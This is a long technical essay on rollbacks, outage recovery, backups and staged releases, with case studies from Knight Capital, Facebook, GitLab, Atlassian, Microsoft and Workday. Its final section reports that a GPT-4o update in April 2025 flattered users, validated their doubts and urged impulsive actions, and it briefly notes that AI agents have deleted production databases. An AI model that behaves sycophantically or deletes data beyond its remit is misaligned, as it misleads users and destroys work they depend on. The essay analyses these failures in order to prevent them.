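On 1 August 2012, engineers at Knight Capital, a US stock trading firm, tried to fix a faulty deployment by uninstalling the new code, which made the fault worse. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, the SEC. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

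Knight's order router took large "parent" orders and sent them to the exchanges as smaller "child" orders. One of its functions, Power Peg, had been out of use since 2003, but its code was still on the servers. Power Peg used a count of the shares it had already traded to determine when to stop. In 2005 programmers moved the code that kept this count and didn't retest Power Peg. From then on, if anyone turned Power Peg on, it would send orders indefinitely.

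In July 2012 Knight was preparing to join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, so a "yes" on an order, which had once started Power Peg, would now send the order through the new programme. From 27 July technicians installed the code on a few servers at a time over several days. One technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight didn't require a second person to check the installation, and nobody checked it.

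Knight deployed the code in stages but released it all at once when the programme began on 1 August, so the fault had no chance to show in the days between stages. It first showed at about 8:01 that morning, when an internal system began sending staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

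After the market opened, seven servers handled the programme's orders correctly. The eighth kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Engineers searched for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven working servers. The incoming orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg started on those servers too.

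In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced roughly 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The SEC's order doesn't separate losses before the removal from losses after it, so it doesn't show how much the failed rollback cost.

Knight's engineers restored the old code, but orders still used the flag with its new meaning. To return fully to the state of 31 July, they would also have had to clear the flag or refuse the programme's orders. A downgrade test could have exposed the problem beforehand. The team would have reinstalled the old version on one test server, sent it an order with the flag set and seen the child orders pile up.

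According to the SEC, a simple double-check of the deployment could have found the missed server, and Knight could have caught the fault before the market opened by monitoring the emails. The SEC also found that technical staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. This guidance matters most here because disconnecting the router would have stopped the losses from growing, regardless of which code was on the servers.

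An automatic limit would have stopped the orders faster than any person could. The unexplained trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion in total, so if they grew at an even pace, they passed $2 million in the first second.

### Facebook: repair tools that needed the broken network

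Unlike Knight's engineers, engineers at Facebook (now Meta) could not reach their servers during an outage on 4 October 2021. The outage also took down WhatsApp and Instagram. It began at around 11:39 a.m. Eastern time and ended that evening, according to Communications of the ACM.

Facebook (2021) published an explanation the next day. During routine maintenance, somebody ran a command meant to assess the capacity of the backbone, the private network that links the company's data centres. The command disconnected the entire backbone. Facebook's tool for checking such commands should have blocked it, but the tool had a bug.

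A safety rule then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS (address lookup) servers are in smaller sites around the world. If one of these sites loses contact with the data centres, its DNS servers stop announcing their addresses to the rest of the internet, so that users go to a healthy site instead. With the backbone down, every site lost contact at once and stopped announcing, so nobody could find the DNS servers even though they were still running.

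To undo the command, engineers had to connect to the company's equipment, but their normal connection used the network that was down. Their out-of-band access, a separate connection meant for such emergencies, had also failed, and many of their diagnostic tools needed DNS. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where strict security slowed them down. The buildings are hard to enter, and the routers are designed to be hard to modify even with physical access. The engineers could confirm the cause and restore the backbone only once they were on site.

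The company argues in its account that slower recovery from a rare event is an acceptable tradeoff for better everyday security. This is reasonable for locked doors and hardened routers, but less so for repair tools that stop working without DNS, since a tool can keep its own list of the addresses it needs with little loss of security.

Outages at other companies have also blocked the tools or updates needed to fix them. During the AWS outage in October 2025, key internal tools needed DynamoDB, which was unreachable. CrowdStrike's corrected file couldn't reach computers that crashed before they could download it.

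To look for these dependencies, a team can block a few engineers from the main network at a quiet hour and ask them to roll back a harmless change using only the emergency route. Facebook already ran "storm" drills that took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, but it had never simulated the loss of the backbone.

Network engineers can also make some changes temporary by default. The router applies the new settings, then restores the old ones after perhaps ten minutes unless an engineer reconnects and confirms the change. An engineer who has cut off their own access then only has to wait. This works for settings the router has saved, so whether it would have reversed Facebook's command depends on what the command did.

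### Azure Front Door: how far to trust the saved copy

Even when the rollback tools work, engineers need a good version to return to. Many systems keep a "last known good" copy of their configuration and replace it whenever a newer configuration passes the health checks, so a faulty configuration that passes them overwrites the good copy.

In the Azure Front Door outage of 29 October 2025, faulty settings passed the checks at every stage because the software crashed only later, during a clean-up task. If a system saves whatever passes as "good", it will save settings like these, and rolling back to them will bring the crash back.

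Restoring a saved configuration can also take hours. Microsoft's *MO1181369* (2025), an alert to Microsoft 365 customers, dates the disruption from 15:45 UTC to 00:05 the next day, or eight hours and 20 minutes. CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* reports that Microsoft blocked further configuration changes and began deploying its last known good configuration at 17:40. It deployed the configuration in phases, and engineers started recovering machines by hand at 18:45. More than three quarters of the outage came after the rollback began.

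Blocking changes was a sensible early step. It stops the faulty settings from spreading and keeps the deployment tool from overwriting a good saved copy with a bad one while engineers look for the cause.

Keeping several copies helps only if some of them are old enough to predate the fault. If the shop changes its settings every hour and keeps the last three versions, a fault that takes five hours to show will be in all three. The shop could also keep yesterday's version and last week's, which would take up almost no extra storage. However, going back that far also removes every legitimate change made since. On a service that holds settings for hundreds of thousands of customers, that could break many of their websites. Once engineers have identified the faulty setting, it may be better to delete only that setting from the newest copy.

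The team should also wait before labelling a configuration "good". If a clean-up task runs every six hours, they should wait until it has run at least once with the new settings. During an outage there is no time to wait for the scheduled run, but engineers can load the saved copy at one site and start the task by hand before sending the copy everywhere.

### When the overload outlasts its cause

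Sometimes a service stays down even though the rollback worked. Engineers call this a metastable failure. The original fault overloads the service, and the overload sustains itself after the fault is gone. Retries are a common cause.

Suppose the shop's servers can handle 300 requests a second and normally receive 200. They process requests in order of arrival. A customer's software waits two seconds for an answer and makes up to three attempts. At noon a bad configuration cuts capacity to 100 requests a second, and the team rolls it back one minute later.

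During that minute a queue forms. Within seconds the wait exceeds the two-second timeout, so the customers' software retries, and each new request is soon sent three times. The servers then receive 600 requests a second. They can't detect which requests have timed out, so they spend time preparing answers that will never be used.

By 12:01 the queue holds about 28,000 requests. The rollback restores the full capacity of 300 requests a second, but the queue would take 93 seconds to clear, so every new request also times out and triggers retries. The servers still receive 600 requests a second, so the queue grows by 300 a second. The site remains completely down even though the configuration is correct and the number of customers is normal.

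Limiting retries changes the outcome. In the right-hand column, the customers' software may send at most one retry for every ten new requests.

| | Up to three attempts each | Retries limited to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a second once retries begin | 600 | 220 |
| Queue when the team rolls back | about 28,000 | about 7,100 |
| Queue after the rollback | grows by 300 a second | shrinks by 80 a second |
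| Recovery without further action | none | after about a minute and a half |

The example also shows that ordinary capacity figures can mislead. The shop receives 200 requests a second and has capacity for 300, but when each request is attempted three times, it can recover by itself only if fewer than 100 new requests arrive each second. Above that level, the site may run normally for months until a short fault causes an overload from which it can't recover by itself. A company that runs its servers closer to capacity to save money goes further above that level without seeing any difference on a normal day.

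If the team has no limit on retries, it has to reduce the load by hand. Letting in only a quarter of the customers would cut the total to at most 150 requests a second, and the queue of 28,000 would clear in about three minutes. The team could also throw the queue away, since most of those customers have given up, and then readmit people gradually. Either method is much easier if engineers have built the control beforehand and know how to use it. Servers can also help by dropping any request that has waited more than two seconds.

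Restarts can sustain an overload just as retries can, and they did so at Google in June 2025 after the kill switch had stopped the crashes. When Facebook brought its services back in 2021, it avoided another major failure by increasing the load gradually, as its engineers had practised in the storm drills. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and the engineers expected that restoring all the traffic at once could damage anything from electrical systems to caches.

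### Microsoft 365: no recent change to undo

On 12 November 2026 an overload brought down much of Microsoft 365, and there was no recent faulty release to roll back. Most users of Exchange Online, its email service, couldn't open their mailboxes. The disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC that day to 16:10 the next, though some users had partial access, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a summary of the final report.

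The defect was almost four months old. In July, Microsoft had updated the network gateway servers that pass users' traffic to services such as email. According to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, the update passed its load tests and then ran worldwide without trouble. Under heavy load, however, parts of a Windows process competed for the same lock and used up the server's processing power and memory. Microsoft had mostly tested on weaker machines with fewer processor cores. Testers often assume that a program that copes on a weak machine will cope on a strong one, but this problem gets worse with more cores because more parts of the program can compete at once.

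Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the final version from 20 November, names three conditions that together exposed the defect. Planned maintenance had reduced the number of available servers, traffic from the chat service Teams had moved to the email gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft considers this combination normal and says it would have been harmless without the defect. The preliminary report had put the lost capacity at nearly 14% and attributed it to an unrelated issue from the day before, an explanation that the final report replaces.

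When a gateway server stopped responding, the system automatically sent its traffic to the others. Redundancy is supposed to work this way, but it depends on the other servers being healthy, and these all had the same defect. Each failure also increased the load on the remaining servers, which made the next failure more likely. With 14% of the servers down, each remaining one receives about 16% more traffic than usual. With half down it receives twice the usual traffic, and with 80% down, five times. The share of unresponsive servers peaked at more than 80% within two hours.

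When servers came back, they immediately received the waiting traffic and failed again, as in the shop's example. Constantin reports that Microsoft had not designed its automatic recovery for a failure this broad. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president, explained that rollback, staged releases and feature flags couldn't quickly reverse a change from several months earlier. With most of the gateways already down, engineers instead rolled forward by writing a new update that returned the affected part of Windows to its previous behaviour.

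The usual advice to roll back first and diagnose later is of little use in such a case, because engineers may spend the first hour reversing harmless changes. Ending the maintenance or moving the Teams traffic elsewhere might have helped in the first few minutes. Once most servers were down, these steps probably would not have been enough, because the waiting traffic overwhelmed each server as it returned.

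A permanent flag around the changed code would have let Microsoft switch back without writing new code. But teams normally delete such flags after a few weeks, for good reasons. The old code also might not have worked after four months of other updates. It makes sense to keep a flag that long only for a few risky changes in programs that everything else depends on, and to test the old setting regularly.

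Load testing would have prepared the team more dependably. In a load test, the team raises the load on every type of machine in use, including the newest, until each one fails, because passing at the expected load shows only that the limit is higher. The team can also repeat the test with a seventh of the servers switched off, which is about the share of capacity Microsoft was missing. If the remaining servers fail, the maintenance needs to wait for a quieter hour or proceed in smaller parts.

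Each server could also refuse traffic above the level it has handled in tests. Some users would see errors at busy times, but the server would keep working for the rest, and one server's failure would be less likely to cause another's. The same limit protects servers as they restart. It has to be lower than the load that triggers the defect, which is another reason to test servers until they fail.

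Late notice to customers and undelivered email added to the damage. Microsoft first notified customers about 20 minutes after the widespread disruption began, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026), and plans to improve its automatic notices by the end of the year. It eventually delivered all of its business customers' queued email, but some messages to consumer mailboxes inactive for more than 30 days expired in the queue, and their senders were notified that delivery had failed.

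## Data changes and deletions that reverting code cannot undo

Microsoft's repair got its email gateways working again but could not recover messages that had already expired in the queue. Most rollbacks have a similar limit. A team can reinstall old code because it keeps a copy of every version, but programs usually overwrite an old data value when they save a new one, and reinstalling the old program leaves the new value in place.

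### Six hours of wrong prices

Suppose the shop releases a version at 10:00 that rounds a product's price up to the next whole dollar whenever it saves that product, so $24.10 becomes $25.00. Engineers notice at 16:00 and restore the old version within minutes. By then the faulty version has saved 400 products. Staff had edited only a description or a stock level for 340 of them, and had entered a new price for the other 60.

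The old version rounds correctly, but it reads the damaged prices and so keeps overcharging customers. The team can't work out the original prices from the damaged ones, because $25.00 could have been anything from $24.01 to $25.00. To restore them, it needs a copy of the prices from before 10:00.

The shop made its last backup at 02:00 and takes 500 orders an hour. If the engineers load that backup over the live database at 17:00, they will fix the 340 prices but erase the 7,500 orders placed since the backup, only 300 of which contain a wrong price. Those customers have all paid, and the shop will have no record of what to send them.

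It is much safer to load the backup into a separate database and use it for reference:

| Live records at 17:00 | Condition | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 340 products with no intended price change | Rounded up | Copy the price from the backup |
| 60 products that staff repriced | Rounded up | Enter the new price again, because the backup has only the old one |
| 300 orders with a rounded price | Customer overcharged | Keep the order and refund the difference |
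| 7,200 other orders since 02:00 | Correct | None |

The repair also has to allow for later writes, meaning changes that people and programs make after the copy or after the fault. Perhaps a shop assistant spotted one of the wrong prices at 16:30 and replaced it with a sale price of $19.50. A script that copies every price from the backup would wipe out that correction. The script should therefore change a price only if it is still the damaged one:

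```
UPDATE products SET price = 24.10
WHERE id = 1001 AND price = 25.00
```

The database checks the condition and makes the change in one step, so nobody can alter the price in between. The condition would still give the wrong result if the assistant had deliberately chosen $25.00. A log of the time and author of every price change would resolve such cases, but the team has to start keeping it before anything goes wrong.

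### Recovery point and recovery time

The recovery point is the moment to which data are restored, and later changes are lost unless the team can recover them elsewhere. The recovery time is how long it takes to restore the data and get the service working again. Companies usually set a target for each. Restoring from a nightly backup can lose up to 24 hours of changes, which may be acceptable for a product catalogue but not for payments.

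Point-in-time recovery reduces the loss to minutes or less. The database logs every change, and the team continuously copies the log to other storage. To restore the database, engineers load the last full backup before the chosen moment and replay the log up to that moment. The shop could recreate its database as it stood at 09:59, including the 4,000 orders placed since the backup. Loading that copy over the live database would still erase 3,500 orders placed after 10:00, so this copy should also go into a separate database.

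The shop would have to pay to store the log, and replaying it takes time. If replay runs ten times as fast as the original activity, 20 hours of changes take two hours to replay. The method also can't restore data to a point earlier than the oldest backup and log the team has kept.

A replica is a second database that continuously copies the first. It protects against machine failure, but it normally copies a mistaken deletion within seconds, so it cannot replace a backup.

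### GitLab, January 2017

On 31 January 2017 an engineer at GitLab accidentally deleted most of the live database behind GitLab.com. The company then looked for a copy to restore (GitLab, *Postmortem of database outage of January 31*, 2017).

GitLab.com had one main database and one replica. Heavy load that evening made the replica fall so far behind that engineers had to rebuild it by emptying its data directory and copying everything from the main database. The copying tool normally printed nothing while it waited for the main database to respond, but the engineers on duty didn't know that. At about 23:30 UTC, one of them suspected that leftover files were the problem and went to empty the replica's directory again, but ran the command on the main database by mistake. The engineer stopped it within a second or two, but it had already removed about 300 gigabytes.

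| Possible source | What the engineers found |
|---|---|
| Replica | They had already emptied it for the rebuild |
| Daily export to Amazon storage | The storage was empty, because the export tool was too old for the database and stopped with an error |
| Disk snapshots in Azure | GitLab had enabled them for its file servers but not for its databases |
| Snapshots for the test environment | Two existed, one almost 24 hours old and one about six hours old |

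The export job had emailed its errors, but the receiving mail server rejected the messages because they lacked the right authentication. Nobody was responsible for testing the backups either, so the errors went unnoticed. The six-hour-old snapshot existed only because an engineer had wanted fresh data for a load test that day.

GitLab restored that snapshot, but copying it back took about 18 hours because the test environment used cheap, slow disks. The company permanently lost changes made from 17:20 until the deletion, including at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and roughly 700 user accounts. Customers' code was in separate storage and survived, so GitLab could recreate the lost projects in a basic form.

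The engineers also moved the counters that number new records ahead by 100,000, so that no new record would reuse the number of a lost one. Otherwise an old link to a lost comment might have opened someone else's new comment. Afterwards GitLab began taking hourly snapshots and set up a public page to monitor its backups. It also planned to automate restore tests and to make someone responsible for the safety of its data.

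### Changing a database's structure in steps

Some releases change the structure of a database as well as its contents. Suppose the shop decides to store prices as whole cents, so that 24.10 becomes 2410 in a new column. If one release converted every price and deleted the old column, reinstalling the previous version of the program would not bring the column back, so that version would no longer work.

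An expand-and-contract migration applies two-phase deployment to this problem. The team adds the new structure beside the old one and removes the old one last.

| Step | Program writes | Program reads | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Add an empty column for cents | Old column | Old column | Drop the new column |
| 2. Write both columns | Both | Old column | Reinstall the previous version |
| 3. Copy existing prices across | Both | Old column | Clear the new column and copy again |
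| 4. Switch reads | Both | New column | Reinstall the previous version |
| 5. Stop writing the old column | New column | New column | Copy recent prices back first |
| 6. Drop the old column | New column | New column | Restore from a backup |

Every server must be writing both columns before the copying starts. Otherwise a server still on the old version could change a price that the team has already copied, and the new column would keep the old price. The copying script should fill in only empty cells, so that it doesn't overwrite a price somebody has just saved. Before switching reads, the team can count the rows where the two columns differ and find out why.

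This takes at least three deployments instead of one, and the waits between them can make the work last weeks. Each save does slightly more work in the meantime, and copying a large table can slow the database unless the script works in small batches. Teams also forget the last step and leave unused columns behind. Leaving an unused column in place is much less harmful than dropping it too early, so it makes sense to keep it until rare jobs, such as the monthly invoices, have run without it.

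The method protects against a faulty change to the data's structure, but it does not protect against a faulty calculation. A program that rounds prices wrongly would write the wrong price to both columns.

### Delaying deletion

With soft deletion, a program marks a record as deleted and hides it, and a separate job erases it after a waiting period. Until then, removing the mark restores the record. This takes seconds and doesn't disturb other customers' records, so it avoids most of the problems with later writes.

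The shop pays for extra storage, and every query has to leave out the hidden records. If one doesn't, the shop might send a parcel to an address the customer deleted last week. Privacy law can also set a deadline for erasing personal data, which limits the waiting period. Soft deletion would not have saved GitLab's database, because the engineer deleted the files that held its records.

Atlassian, which makes Jira and other software for organising work, did not have soft deletion for whole customer sites in April 2022. According to the company's review, Atlassian (2022), engineers wanted to remove an obsolete app from customers' sites. The team that requested the deletion supplied the sites' identifiers instead of the app's. The deletion interface accepted both kinds of identifier and deleted whatever they referred to, without a warning.

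Several checks missed the mistake. Reviewers checked how the script called the interface but didn't check the list of identifiers. A run in the test environment could not reveal the problem, because those identifiers didn't exist there. The engineers first ran the script successfully on 30 live sites, but the list for those sites dated from before the misunderstanding and had the correct identifiers, so this run didn't test the data the script would use next.

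On 5 April the script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers in 23 minutes. Monitoring raised no alarm because the script used a standard deletion process. A customer reported a problem after eight minutes, but Atlassian didn't start its major incident process until 16 minutes after the script had finished. Most affected customers couldn't use the normal support form because it required the address of a working site. The script had also deleted many of the contact details that Atlassian needed to reach them.

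Atlassian had backups that nobody could alter, kept them for 30 days and regularly tested restoring from them. But each database held the data of many customers, most of whom were still using the service. Restoring whole databases would have erased those customers' new work, so engineers had to extract each deleted site's data and add it back to the live databases. They had done this for single sites but had no automated way to do it for hundreds.

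The engineers' original procedure for restoring sites had about 70 steps and took roughly 48 hours for each batch. It created new sites with new identifiers, so they had to update every record and third-party app that referred to the old ones. At that pace the work would have taken three weeks. From 9 April they developed a procedure that reused the old identifiers, which removed more than half of the steps and took about 12 hours per site. All customers had their sites back by 18 April, up to 14 days after the deletion.

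Atlassian restored most data to five minutes before the deletion, which met its recovery point target of one hour, but it missed its recovery time target. A company can have complete, recent backups and still take too long to restore from them.

Atlassian then blocked bulk site deletions and decided that deletions should be soft, happen in stages and have a tested way to reverse them. In a progress update that November, it described a planned control that would make a site inaccessible for 14 days before deleting it (Atlassian, 2022). A customer who loses access will probably complain within that time, and the administrator can then ask for the site to be restored.

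### Protecting backups and practising restores

An account that can delete a database can often delete its backups too. A faulty script, an intruder with a stolen password or an AI agent could then remove both, and AI agents have already deleted production databases. The team should keep at least one copy under a separate account, where the production system can add backups but no account can delete them before a set date. The team must pay to store every copy until that date, even one made by mistake. It also has to protect the encryption keys in the same way, because a backup is useless without its key.

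In a restore drill, the team loads a backup into a separate environment and checks that the service works with it. The newest record in the restored copy shows the actual recovery point, and timing the drill gives the recovery time. A single drill would have exposed GitLab's missing exports. Drills should also match the size of a plausible disaster, since Atlassian could restore one site but struggled to restore 883. Atlassian planned to practise first on artificial sites and to make each quarter's exercise larger.

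Restore drills take machines and staff time, and they carry some risk. A restored copy of the shop's database contains real customers' records and perhaps a queue of unsent emails, which the program may send as soon as it starts. For this reason, GitLab removed webhooks, which are automatic messages to other systems, from its test copies. As a result, during the outage it had to recover the webhooks from a second copy of the snapshot.

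Work on a recovery site damaged live data at Workday on 13 November 2026. Workday's software handles payroll, timekeeping and benefits for more than 11,500 organisations. Digital Matters' *Workday Outage* (2026) quotes the company's notice to customers, as relayed by Washington University in St. Louis. Workday was checking weekly maintenance at its recovery site when services there "unexpectedly connected to Production databases" and left data "in an inconsistent state". The notice doesn't mention writes to the databases, but Hochstein describes the services as having written to them. That is the most likely explanation, since programs that only read data don't normally make it inconsistent.

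Workday put the affected customers' systems into maintenance mode. International Business Times' *Workday Down?* (2026) reports that employees couldn't clock in or out, check their pay or manage benefits. The system went offline at about 5:15 PM Eastern time, and a spokesperson said service was back by 11 AM the next day, nearly 18 hours later. The customer notice refers to one data centre, but the spokesperson mentioned two. Workday has not said how many customers lost access. McGreevy (2026), in *Software company with thousands of Fortune 500 clients joins Microsoft*, gives a figure of 11,500 companies, which matches Workday's total number of customers.

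Taking the service offline was disruptive but probably sensible, because new timesheets and payroll changes would otherwise have built on inconsistent data and made the repair harder. Employees' working hours also went unrecorded while it was offline, so Digital Matters advises employers to check timesheets for both days before the next payroll run.

Workday has not explained publicly why the recovery site could reach the live databases. In general, a recovery site should have passwords only for its own databases, and the network should block any other connection. Staff would then have to grant access during a real disaster, an extra recovery step that they would need to practice.

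### Effects that have left the system

Backups can't reverse a card charge or a delivery, because someone else holds the records and goods. In *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, Colombo and Pace distinguish a rollback, which leaves no trace of the original action, from a compensation, which offsets the action as far as possible. A bank can return a mistaken transfer, but both payments stay on the statement, and there may be a fee. In another of their examples, a bookshop can freely undo an order until it books a shipment. After that, it has to arrange a return because it can't alter the shipping company's records.

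A saga is a method for organising such compensating actions. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced it in 1987 for long database tasks that would otherwise lock records for too long. The task becomes a series of short steps, each of which takes effect immediately and has its own compensating action. If a step fails, the program compensates for the steps it has already completed, usually in reverse order. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* applies the method to tasks that involve several services. For an order in the shop, the saga might be:

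| Step | Compensating action |
|---|---|
| Reserve the shoes | Release them |
| Charge the card | Refund the charge |
| Book a courier | Cancel the booking |
| Email a confirmation | Email a correction |

If no courier is available, the program refunds the charge and releases the shoes. The program sends the email last because nobody can recall it. Other customers can see the effects of a saga before it finishes, so someone may find the shoes sold out and buy a pair elsewhere minutes before they become available again.

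Programmers have to write compensating actions specifically for each application, as Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* points out. This code rarely runs, so it needs deliberate testing. Microsoft also advises making the actions safe to repeat, so each refund needs its own identifier, just as each purchase does. For temporary faults, Microsoft suggests retrying the failed step before compensating for the completed ones.

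A saga can also fail because of timing. arc42, a reference work for software architects, describes a charge that goes through after its refund. If the card company is slow to answer, the shop may assume that the charge has failed and cancel the order. If the charge then succeeds, the customer has paid for a cancelled order. The shop should confirm the final status of the charge with the card company before it closes the order.

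The 300 overcharged customers need compensating actions too. Before sending each refund, the shop should check whether the customer has already cancelled the order and received a full refund. Other effects, such as the exposure of customers' addresses to a stranger, have no adequate compensating action.

### A test for any change to data

Before approving a change to data, a reviewer can ask what the team will save first, who can restore it, how long the copy will be kept and how restoring it would affect later writes. Suppose the shop plans to delete 20,000 customer accounts that nobody has used for five years.

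| Question | Weak answer | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does the team save first? | Last night's backup of everything | A fresh copy of these accounts and their orders, which someone has opened and checked |
| Who can restore it? | The engineer who wrote the script | Anyone on duty, using written steps, while the script's own account cannot delete the copy |
| How long does the copy last? | Seven days | Until customers have had a reasonable chance to notice, within any legal limit on keeping their data |
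| What happens to later writes? | The restore replaces the whole database | The restore adds back only missing accounts and leaves alone any that customers have since created again |

The team can check these answers by deleting and then restoring 20 accounts from the final list of 20,000. A trial with a different list would repeat Atlassian's mistake.

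## Releasing AI models, prompts and settings in stages

An update to an AI assistant may replace the model, change the system prompt (the instructions a company places ahead of every conversation), or change a setting, such as how long the model reasons before it answers. All of these affect what users get, so each is a deployment and should go through the same stages as a new version of a program. It is much harder to tell whether the assistant still answers customers well after an update than to count whether 20 deleted accounts were restored.

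### The stages for an assistant

Suppose the shop has an assistant that answers customers' questions, and the team wants to add a line to its system prompt asking for shorter answers. The team first runs the old and new prompts offline on stored questions with known good answers. It can then try shadow running the new prompt on copies of live questions. This tests only one reply at a time, because a customer's next message responds to what the old version wrote.

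The team next releases the new version to a canary group of perhaps 5% of customers, then to larger groups, with a bake time after each. As with a percentage rollout of a flag, the team should select customers rather than individual messages, so that no conversation switches versions halfway through.

Restoring an old prompt takes seconds, but restoring an old model can take much longer because a large model needs many specialised processors and somebody has to keep the old one running or load it again. Conversations also carry over to the old version. If the new version promised a customer a discount, that promise stays in the conversation after the rollback, and the old version may build on it.

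### Why quality is hard to monitor

A canary's error rate and response times can look perfect even when the assistant is giving bad advice. A failing program usually returns an error code, but an assistant returns bad advice as a successful answer, just as quickly as good advice.

A model can also answer the same question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next, which makes small changes in quality hard to detect. Suppose the shop's old prompt gets 80% of test questions right and the new one 77%. By the formula for sizing a canary, the team needs about 2,900 questions per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. With 200 questions per version, the expected difference is only six correct answers, which chance can easily produce or hide. Giving both versions the same questions and asking each question several times helps.

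Teams therefore rely on indirect measures, such as customers' ratings or scores from a second AI model. Both can reward bad answers. Customers may give a thumbs-up to an assistant that tells them their broken kettle is covered by the guarantee, then find out weeks later that it isn't. More traffic makes the team more confident in the wrong verdict without correcting the error.

The team can detect some faults by counting how often customers repeat a question, ask for a person or return an item after following the assistant's advice. It could also keep 1% of customers on the old version for a month, as a control group for detecting harm that appears slowly. The team would then have to pay to run two versions, and those customers would miss any improvement that month.

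### GPT-4o, April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with them too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's review.

The offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. OpenAI then gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions much as a canary release does, and those users seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems.

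The only warning came from experienced OpenAI staff, who talk with each new model before release. Some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update despite their impressions because the numbers were favourable and users in the test had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

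The test users' approval was poor evidence because the update had been trained partly on user approval. It combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. An A/B test that measures immediate reactions also misses those changes.

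The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see from users' feedback and its own data that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it made a partial fix by changing the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model. The rollback took about 24 hours, longer than many companies take to restore a program, because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Free users got the old version back first, and paying users were to follow later on 29 April, according to The Decoder (2025).

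OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and promised to treat faults in behaviour, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a release even when the A/B test results are good. It also planned an early test phase for volunteers and more detailed notes on small updates.

Giving testers' impressions more weight is sensible, but a remark that a model feels off is hard to act on, and few releases would go out if every such remark stopped one. A team could instead run a longer canary and a specific test whenever a tester raises a concern. To test for sycophancy, it might describe 500 plainly bad plans to each version of the model and count how many each version endorses.

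### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Three separate changes made Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, worse for some users in the spring of 2026. One altered a setting, another the way the tool handled conversation history, and the third the system prompt. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, gives the dates and causes.

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Why checks did not stop it |
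|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium, to shorten waits | 4 March | 7 April | Tests showed only slightly worse results and much shorter waits |
| Old reasoning deleted when a user resumed a session after an hour's break | 26 March | 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, and tests didn't reproduce it |
| Instruction to write shorter messages | 16 April | 20 April | The tests used before release showed no loss of quality |

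Anthropic made the first change as a deliberate trade-off and told users about it in the program. Users could switch back to high effort, but most kept the default. After more complaints, Anthropic restored the higher setting.

Several human and automated code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's staff did not catch the bug in the second change. After an hour's break, Claude kept losing the record of why it had made earlier edits, so it became forgetful and repeated itself. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions run from a command line. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

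This bug appeared only after a session had sat idle for more than an hour, so a canary shorter than that could not have caught it. A longer canary might have caught it without anyone judging the quality of answers. The deletions also stopped the system from reusing text it had already processed, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. The amount of reused text would probably have differed sharply between the canary and a control group.

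Anthropic had tested the third change for several weeks, but it found the fault only when it removed lines from the system prompt to measure each line's effect, using a wider range of tests. One of these showed a 3% drop.

The complaints were a slow and confusing signal. Anthropic began investigating them in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. Two of the changes were live together for 12 days, and each affected different users. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported the complaints on 14 April, after Anthropic had fixed the second fault and before it released the third change. Anyone who checked the software that week for the cause of the complaints would have found nothing wrong.

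Counting the assistant's actions may work better than counting complaints. One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it to editing it straight away. InfoQ (2026) notes that Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of Laurenzo's claims, but the symptoms closely match the three causes. Anthropic could run a similar count for each new version. A shift towards editing would only be a warning sign, though, because a better model might also need less preparation.

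Anthropic promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to the system prompt, separately for each model, and to have more staff use exactly the version that customers get. For any change that might make Claude less capable, it will add soak periods (its term for bake times) and gradual rollouts. It has not said how long the soak periods will last. To catch the first two faults, they would need to be long enough for users to resume old sessions and compare results over several days' work.

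### Gates inside a laboratory

A model can do harm before any customer uses it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes three stages for the company's most capable models: research, use by staff and public release. A Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that a model and the safeguards around it have to pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. An internal advisory group can examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

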